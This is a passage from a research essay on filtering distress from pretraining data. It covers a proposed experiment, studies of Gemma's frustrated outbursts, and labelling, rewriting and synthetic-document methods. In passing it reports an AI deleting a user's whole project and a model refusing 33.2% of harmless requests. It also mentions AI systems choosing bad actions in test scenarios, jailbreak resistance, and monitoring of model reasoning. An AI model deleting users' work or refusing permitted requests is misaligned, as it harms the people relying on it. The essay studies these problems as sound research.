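Neither corpus contains exchanges in which someone in despair receives a good response. Support forums have many, as well as bad ones, but a filter that deletes whole threads would remove the replies with the posts. Premise 4 is therefore most plausible for responding to distress, less plausible for recognising it, and least plausible for discussing it.

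### Premise 5: later training would not repair the loss

Later training can restore some abilities with little data, as *DETER* showed with small medical models. Demszky and colleagues found something similar for emotion recognition when they fine-tuned BERT on other emotion datasets, with and without training it on GoEmotions first. Training on GoEmotions first helped when the new dataset supplied between 100 and 1,000 labelled examples, but made no difference when they used 80% of the dataset.

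A developer with enough labelled examples can therefore probably repair the model's ability to recognise named emotions. Examples of good replies are harder to supply, because the right reply depends on the person and few clinicians have time to write thousands. The developer also has to know which situations the model has missed.

More training doesn't always close the gap between a model's performance on neutral and emotional text. Reichman and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B answer factual questions about passages with different emotional tones. It got 48% right on neutral passages, 34% on sad ones and 31% on angry ones. After fine-tuning on such passages, it scored 58%, 49% and 42% respectively. The gap between neutral and sad passages shrank from 14 points to 9, but the gap between neutral and angry passages only fell from 17 to 16. The questions about angry passages may have been harder.

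Some successful repairs also look a lot like more pretraining. *EmoLLM* (2026) describes a model trained to reason about people's emotions before replying. Its developers first continued pretraining and trained the model on examples, then used reinforcement learning. When they skipped the first stage, scores fell on their measures of emotional improvement, appropriateness and success. If developers have to put the filtered kind of text back to repair a model, filtering achieved less than it seemed to.

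Premise 5 is the hardest to judge because every model in these studies had been trained on ordinary human writing about emotion before the later training began.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would pretrain matched models on five versions of one corpus.

| Version | What the researchers delete | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Only the test items | Baseline |
| Toxicity filter | Documents with high toxicity scores | Checks the known effect in the same models |
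| Distress filter | Documents that express distress, whoever feels it | Main test |
| First-person removal | Only writers' accounts of their own distress | Separates testimony from descriptions |
| Random removal | The same amount of text, regardless of emotion | Shows the effect of losing text of any kind |

The four reduced versions should each lose the same share of tokens, perhaps 5%. If first-person removal deletes only 1%, the researchers would delete another 4% at random. Every model should train for the same number of tokens. The random version's deletions should also come from the same websites and genres as the distress filter's. Otherwise, the distress-filtered model might do worse because it was trained on fewer informal conversations.

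The researchers should then measure what each filter did. Trhlik and colleagues used a list that links words to emotions and calculated, for each corpus,

emotion score = words linked to the emotion / all eligible words

This check takes little compute and would show whether a toxicity filter also reduces sadness or fear in the text. It would miss despair expressed without emotional words, so people should also read samples of the deleted and remaining text. This audit would test premise 3 before anyone trained a model.

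The effect of filtering could depend heavily on model size. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri and Duchi (2026) studied general performance when compute is plentiful and text is scarce, and concluded that, with enough compute, training on unfiltered text works best. The medical filters also had more effect on larger models, though a larger corpus would let more distressed text through. The experiment therefore needs at least three model sizes, such as 400 million, 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, with three runs of each of the five versions at each size, or 45 runs in total.

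Small versions of the experiment need only modest compute. Li and colleagues trained each of their 1-billion-parameter models in under 12 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 processors. Training three such models on each version of the corpus, fifteen in all, would take fewer than 2,900 processor-hours. A model seven times as large, trained on seven times as much text, needs about 49 times the compute, so fifteen runs at that scale would take up to 141,000 processor-hours.

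### What to test

GoEmotions would be a good starting point for testing how well models recognize emotions, because it labels anger, fear, sadness, grief and remorse separately. Researchers should prompt the models or fine-tune them on only a few hundred examples, since heavy fine-tuning could hide a difference between models trained on filtered and unfiltered text. They would also need more examples of grief than GoEmotions contains.

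GoEmotions comments are at most 30 tokens long, and their labels record what other people thought the writer felt. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025) uses Reddit posts averaging 259 words in which writers name their own emotions. It hides the emotion word and tests whether the model can supply it. Longer texts can help models recognise distress. On one depression test, Longformer's F1 rose from 63.4 to 75.5 when it could read 4,096 tokens of a person's posts instead of 512. *BRIGHTER* (2025), which has human emotion labels in 28 languages, could be used to test whether a filter does more damage outside English.

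To test how well the models discuss distress, the researchers could ask them some questions that can be answered from a textbook, such as how panic affects breathing, and others that depend on first-hand accounts, such as why someone might hide a panic attack from a partner. Clinicians and people who have had panic attacks could grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

The response test could use Goel and colleagues' 1,504 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide, if the researchers first delete those posts from every version of the corpus. They should report each kind of crisis separately, because an average could hide a loss where it would do the most damage. In *Between Help and Harm* (2025), every model gave the most harmful or inappropriate responses to messages about self-harm, followed by suicidal ideation, while most models did best on anxiety and substance abuse.

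The test should also include matched pairs of indirect messages like the one about the dog, in which one writer is planning suicide and the other is moving abroad. The two messages would differ just enough for clinicians to tell them apart. The researchers should count both missed warnings and false alarms, because otherwise a model could score well by treating every writer as suicidal.

To test steering, researchers could push each model away from writing in a distressed voice until its ability to predict ordinary text had fallen by the same small amount. They would then compare how calm each model's writing had become and how well it still recognised distress in users.

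All these tests should be run before and after identical post-training. Base models don't reliably answer chat messages, but *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) compared them with post-trained models by giving both the same beginning of a reply and measuring the emotion in what they wrote next. It found that post-training amplified expressions of distress in Gemma, Google's family of open models. A researcher who tested only post-trained models could easily attribute such a change to the pretraining data.

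### Which results would settle each premise

| Premise | Results that would support it | Results that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Removing toxic text weakens a model | The toxicity-filtered models recognise hostility less well and are harder to steer than the random-removal models | The two sets of models do equally well |
| 2. The cause is a shortage of examples | The toxicity filter mainly harms recognition of hostility and anger, and the distress filter mainly harms recognition of sadness and fear | Both filters harm all emotions equally, or random removal does the same damage |
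| 3. A distress filter removes most examples | Readers find that most distressed passages are gone | Most remain, especially in fiction, news and history |
| 4. The remaining text doesn't make up for them | Before post-training, the distress-filtered models do worse than the random-removal models at every size | There is no gap, or it disappears in larger models |
| 5. Later training doesn't repair the loss | The gap remains after post-training with many good examples | A modest number of examples closes it |

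The premises could easily hold for some abilities and not for others. For example, a model trained on distress-filtered text might recognise sadness as well as any other model and still miss the message about the dog.

The first-person version would be especially useful to developers deciding which texts to keep. If removing testimony harms the model as much as the whole distress filter does, developers should take most care to keep diaries, memoirs and support forums. If removing it does almost no harm, descriptions by novelists, journalists and clinicians may be enough, and developers could leave out many private accounts of suffering without weakening the model.

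## Ways to change a model's emotional tendencies without deleting text

Developers might filter distress out of pretraining text in the hope of getting a model that stays calm under pressure. This matters in practice because users have reported Google's Gemini deleting an entire project after an apparent crisis of self-worth. But developers can also calm a model without discarding distressed writing, either through further training or by labelling, rewriting or adding to its pretraining text.

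### How researchers provoked distress

The best evidence on where such outbursts come from is *Gemma Needs Help* (March 2026), which tested nine models by rejecting every answer they gave. Some tasks were number puzzles with no solution. Others were ordinary questions, such as what the capital of France is, and even correct answers got the reply "No, that's not right." The conversations lasted three to eight turns.

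Claude Sonnet 4 then found the most negative expression in each reply and scored it from 0 to 10, where 5 means strong negative emotion. Another model rescored 260 replies, and its scores were within one point of Claude's for 78% of them. The scores are still rough, since one reply that received a 0 includes the words "I feel terrible".

Gemma 3 27B scored 5 or more in over 70% of the eight-turn conversations. Every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families did so less than 1% of the time. At its worst, Gemma wrote that it was giving up and filled the reply with crying emojis.

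Gemma's frustration stayed flat when the researchers replaced the rejections with neutral prompts such as "Continue". When they kept the rejections but hid Gemma's earlier replies from it, about 14% of its replies to impossible puzzles scored 5 or more by the fifth turn, compared with about 80% when the earlier replies were visible. Each frustrated reply therefore seems to make another more likely.

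### Pretraining or post-training?

To find out when the tendency arises, the researchers compared the base and post-trained versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo. They took 20 frustrated replies from Gemma, cut them off partway, paraphrased them to disguise Gemma's style, and had each model write 50 continuations of each opening.

The three base models behaved fairly similarly. Each continued replies to ordinary questions that had been cut off where the first emotional words appeared, and 14% of OLMo's continuations scored 5 or more, compared with 8% of Gemma's and 5% of Qwen's. The test used only ten openings, so the order of the three may be due to chance.

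Post-training then increased the differences between the model families. When models continued puzzle replies that had been cut off after 20 neutral tokens, 2% of the continuations from Gemma's base model were highly frustrated, compared with 6% from its post-trained version and none from the post-trained versions of Qwen and OLMo. A base model with at least as strong a tendency towards distress as Gemma's had become one of the calmest assistants in the study.

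### A fix with 280 examples

The researchers then tried to make Gemma's replies calmer. Adding reassurance to the prompts helped, but 10.5% of replies still scored 5 or more. Fine-tuning on 650 calm replies didn't help, and one version made Gemma slightly worse, perhaps because its replies became longer and left more room for outbursts.

Preference training with DPO worked far better. The researchers paired 280 frustrated replies to number puzzles with calm replies to the same puzzles and trained Gemma to prefer the calm ones. Training took 35 updates of eight pairs each. The share of replies scoring 5 or more fell from 35% to 0.3%, and the improvement extended to ordinary questions and hostile users, which the training pairs didn't cover.

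The model became calmer without scoring lower on tests of mathematics, science and reasoning, or on EmoBench, which tests emotional understanding. Measurements of its internal activity also showed less negative emotion, which suggests that the training did more than hide its outward signs.

The fix taught the model to avoid outbursts but not to recover from them. When the researchers started the calmer model in the middle of an extreme outburst, 38% of its continuations still scored 5 or more, about the same as for the base model.

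### What this means for filtering

Given these results, post-training is the obvious place to start for a developer whose model produces panicked responses. It accounts for most of the difference between the model families, and the developer can redo it without repeating pretraining.

Pretraining text may still matter despite these results. All three base models had presumably been trained on plenty of text expressing human distress, and all three sometimes continued such text in the same vein. Post-training might have less to amplify in a model trained on very little of it. The researchers had no access to Gemma's post-training data, so they couldn't identify what went wrong in that stage, and they tested the fix on only one model. They would prefer developers to prevent the instability earlier in training, since suppressing its expression in a more capable model might leave the cause in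 place.

The failure to recover is the best argument for changing the pretraining text, but it supports adding examples of healthy emotional regulation, as Anthropic proposes, rather than filtering out distress. A distress filter might delete some of those examples.

DPO may also work better if the model has had some exposure to distress. It needed frustrated replies to contrast with the calm ones, and Gemma generated them itself. Li and colleagues similarly found that a model's earlier exposure to toxic text helped DPO much more than it helped ordinary fine-tuning. Nobody has tested whether the two results have the same explanation.

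### Labelling distressed text

A developer can keep distressed text in the corpus and put a tag before each passage. The model learns to associate the tag with distressed text, and the developer later prompts it without the tag.

This works because an ordinary model has to guess what kind of passage comes next. Let *f* be a label that is either "distressed" or "calm". The model's prediction is then an average over the two possibilities:

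p(next word | text) = Σ p(next word | text, *f*) × p(*f* | text)

Suppose the text so far makes it 90% likely that the passage is a distressed one, and that the next word is "hopeless" 2% of the time in distressed passages and 0.1% of the time in calm ones. The model will then write "hopeless" with probability 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 0.1%, or about 1.8%. If the developer sets the label to "calm", the probability falls to 0.1%, however gloomy the preceding text is. In principle, this could stop Gemma's earlier outbursts from leading to new ones.

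Korbak and colleagues (2023) marked segments of pretraining text as good or bad according to human preferences. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reduced undesirable output while preserving performance on other tasks. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used a similar method on larger models, with 1.7 billion parameters, and scattered a warning marker through harmful passages. When the finished model writes, a search procedure checks how likely each possible continuation is to lead to the marker and discards the half most likely to do so.

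Castillo and colleagues extended the idea from two labels to 844. They cut documents into segments of 128 tokens and used another model's internal features to detect what each segment contained. Their own model, Mancelle-3B, receives these labels through a separate channel, which the text can't overwrite. It also learns to predict the next segment's labels, so it can write without anyone steering it.

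To test the method, they steered models towards various concepts and had another AI model try to cancel the steering by adding text to the user's request. Mancelle-3B kept 92% of its original score for expressing the concept. Two stronger models of similar size, steered by written instructions, kept 26% and 19%.

Some of that robustness doesn't require labels in pretraining. Pythia-2.8B, an ordinary model that Castillo and colleagues post-trained to follow steering instructions, kept 85%. The difference between the models was much larger when the attacker could optimise the numbers that represent the input, with Mancelle-3B keeping 81% and Pythia at most 42%.

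Labelling text at this level of detail takes a lot of computing. Castillo and colleagues reused their text for nearly ten passes, and labelling still took 5% to 10% of their computing. They estimate that for text used only once, labelling would take about half as much computing as pretraining. Mancelle-3B scored slightly below Pythia on most general tests, which they attribute to the repeated text.

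The scores for resisting attacks are averages over 50 concepts from a general benchmark, so they don't show how well the method controls sadness or fear. Maini and colleagues labelled harmful text and tested whether models complied with harmful requests, but they did not test distress directly either.

A distress label would have to apply to short passages rather than whole documents. An assistant needs to answer calmly when a user writes in despair, and labeling each passage lets the model learn this from documents in which a distressed message gets a calm reply.

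Classifier mistakes would matter less than they do in filtering, because the text stays in the training data. But a classifier like the hypothetical one described earlier would also label many advice columns, clinical pages and condolence letters, and the model would learn to associate the label with those too. Prompting it for unlabelled text might then make it less likely to console people.

### Rewriting harmful text as explanation

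Maini and colleagues also had a language model rewrite harmful web pages so that they explained the harm. In one example, a page about a postcard of a lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent tells a child about racism. The model turned the most harmful pages into moral lessons or refusals of dangerous requests.

Researchers pretrained models on different data mixtures and gave them all safety training, after which the models rarely complied with harmful requests. Differences between the models appeared only when the researchers fine-tuned them on harmless mathematics problems, which tends to erode safety training.

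| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Original text, harmful pages included | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with refusals and moral lessons | 20.0% |

Adding the warning markers and the search procedure brought the rate down to about 8%.

The model trained only on the safest pages, those with a harm score of zero out of five, did worst. Maini and colleagues suggest that it had never learned how to respond to unsafe material. That filter was very strict, however, and a model trained on all but the most harmful pages might have done better.

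A strict filter of this kind would also delete a lot of harmless text. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) applied a classifier from the same project to another web corpus, and 22.6% of documents scored above zero for harm. They had Claude Opus 4.6 check 975 of the documents that got the highest score. Claude agreed with that score for only 2.7% of them and rated 61% as harmless or nearly harmless.

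The final model also refused too many harmless requests, though the rewritten pretraining text probably wasn't the main cause. Minder and colleagues found that it refused 33.2% of harmless requests, compared with 13.6% to 17.2% for their own models, but only 17.3% after they replaced its post-training with their own. Maini and colleagues had found no increase in unnecessary refusals in their own test.

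The experiment concerned harmful content and didn't measure how a model treats a person in distress. Rewriting seems particularly risky for writing about distress because so much of the meaning is in the original wording. Even in the lynching example, the opening of the new version leaves out the town and the year. If a model rewrote every suicide note and diary as an explanation of despair, the corpus would still cover despair but would lose most of the testimony, much like the imaginary corpus of textbooks without patients' voices.

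### Adding examples of good conduct

Developers can also keep the original text and add more of what they want the model to imitate. Tice and colleagues trained a model on unfiltered text plus about 1% added documents in which AI systems behave well. Before post-training, it chose the bad action in 9% of the test scenarios, compared with 45% for the model trained on unfiltered text alone and 31% for the filtered model described earlier.

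The researchers had written the added documents to match those scenarios, which could have inflated the result. But on 1,503 other questions, for which they wrote no documents, adding the documents reduced bad choices from 40% to 6%, while filtering reduced them only to 22%. Combining the two did about as well as adding the documents alone, so the filter contributed little.

The advantage remained after post-training. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Developers may not need to repeat pretraining to get most of this benefit. Post-trained models chose badly 13.2% of the time if the documents had appeared throughout the base model's training, and 15.2% if they had appeared only in the last 1%.

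Tice and colleagues note that many of the added documents describe an AI system considering a harmful action and deciding against it. The filtered model's training data contained almost nothing of the kind, and they suspect that the model never learned the reasons for and against such actions. They still think some text is worth filtering out, such as detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning.

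Adding the documents also lowered the average score on seven general tests, by four percentage points when they appeared throughout training and by two when they appeared late. The scenarios were multiple-choice questions, so they don't measure how a model would act during a long task. The method did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general. All the added documents were about the conduct of AI systems, so the study doesn't show whether stories of people or AI systems staying calm would make a model calmer.

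### Adding reflections to existing documents

Minder and colleagues put their examples inside ordinary documents. They wrote a constitution of 35 articles describing the values an assistant should have. A language model wrote first-person reflections on about 10% of the pretraining documents, commenting on the text in light of those values. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training text. The researchers arranged the training so that the rest of each document continued as if the reflection weren't there.

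Models trained with reflections throughout pretraining followed the constitution better than unmodified or filtered models. They also resisted more attempts to extract harmful answers and made fewer risky choices in moral dilemmas about AI. On the dilemmas, models with 3 billion parameters improved on the unmodified model by about 18 percentage points, but smaller models trained on less text improved by only about 2 points.

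In a smaller experiment directly relevant to filtering, they kept the harmful documents and the reflections but stopped training the model to predict the documents. The model could still read each document before predicting the reflection, yet it followed the constitution hardly better than an unmodified model. The model may therefore learn less from the reflections when it hasn't also learned from the text they discuss.

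The method improved performance on the dilemmas only when post-training used answers in the same reflective voice. Further training on chemistry weakened the models' values and made them much easier to misuse, but mixing in a little of the earlier safety data reversed most of both effects.

Of the methods here, this one deals most directly with emotional text. The constitution has an article on psychological wellbeing that favours "validation of emotional experience", and the annotation guidelines require a reflection to cite a relevant article when a document mentions suicide or self-harm. The constitution test includes questions on every article, but the main results combine all the questions, so they don't show whether the models became better at emotional support.

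Reflections are also comments on a text, not replies to its author. The researchers annotated every document their classifier rated as harmful but only about 6% of the rest, so many quietly sad posts would have received no reflection.

### One post, four treatments

Suppose a corpus contains this invented post from a support forum:

"Five months since they let me go. I still put on a shirt and drive to the library every morning so the kids won't ask. I'm so tired of pretending this gets better."

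The table shows what a model would read after each treatment. The last two columns are judgements, since none of the studies tested this case.

| Treatment | What the model reads | What it could learn | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing | Nothing from this post | That a man who leaves for work each morning may have no job and little hope |
| Labelling | The post, marked as distressed | How such a person writes, and that this is a voice to avoid when the developer asks for calm | How to answer him |
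| Rewriting | "People who lose a job sometimes hide it from their family. They may feel hopeless, and support is available." | The general pattern, and that help exists | The shirt, the library and the way he hints at how bad things are |
| Adding a reply | The post, then: "Keeping that up for five months sounds exhausting. Does anyone know? When you say you're tired, are you having thoughts of suicide?" | How to respond to the details and ask a direct question | What he says next, unless the thread continues |

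Labelling the post and adding a reply would work well together. Only the post would be labelled as distressed, so the model could learn to understand the man without writing like him.

The quality of the replies would matter a great deal. A corpus would need far more of them than clinicians could write, so a developer would probably have a language model write most. Even leading models were weak at calming people down in Rein and colleagues' tests, so a new model trained on millions of their replies could learn the same faults, such as offering a crisis line without mentioning the library.

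The developer would also have to decide whether to train the model to predict the man's post as well as the reply. Loss masking, which Rathi and Radford used on medical text, would keep the post in the model's context without training the model to predict it. That might make the model less likely to write in a despairing voice. But when Minder and colleagues did something similar with harmful documents, most of the benefit of the added text disappeared, so the model might also learn less about how to answer him.
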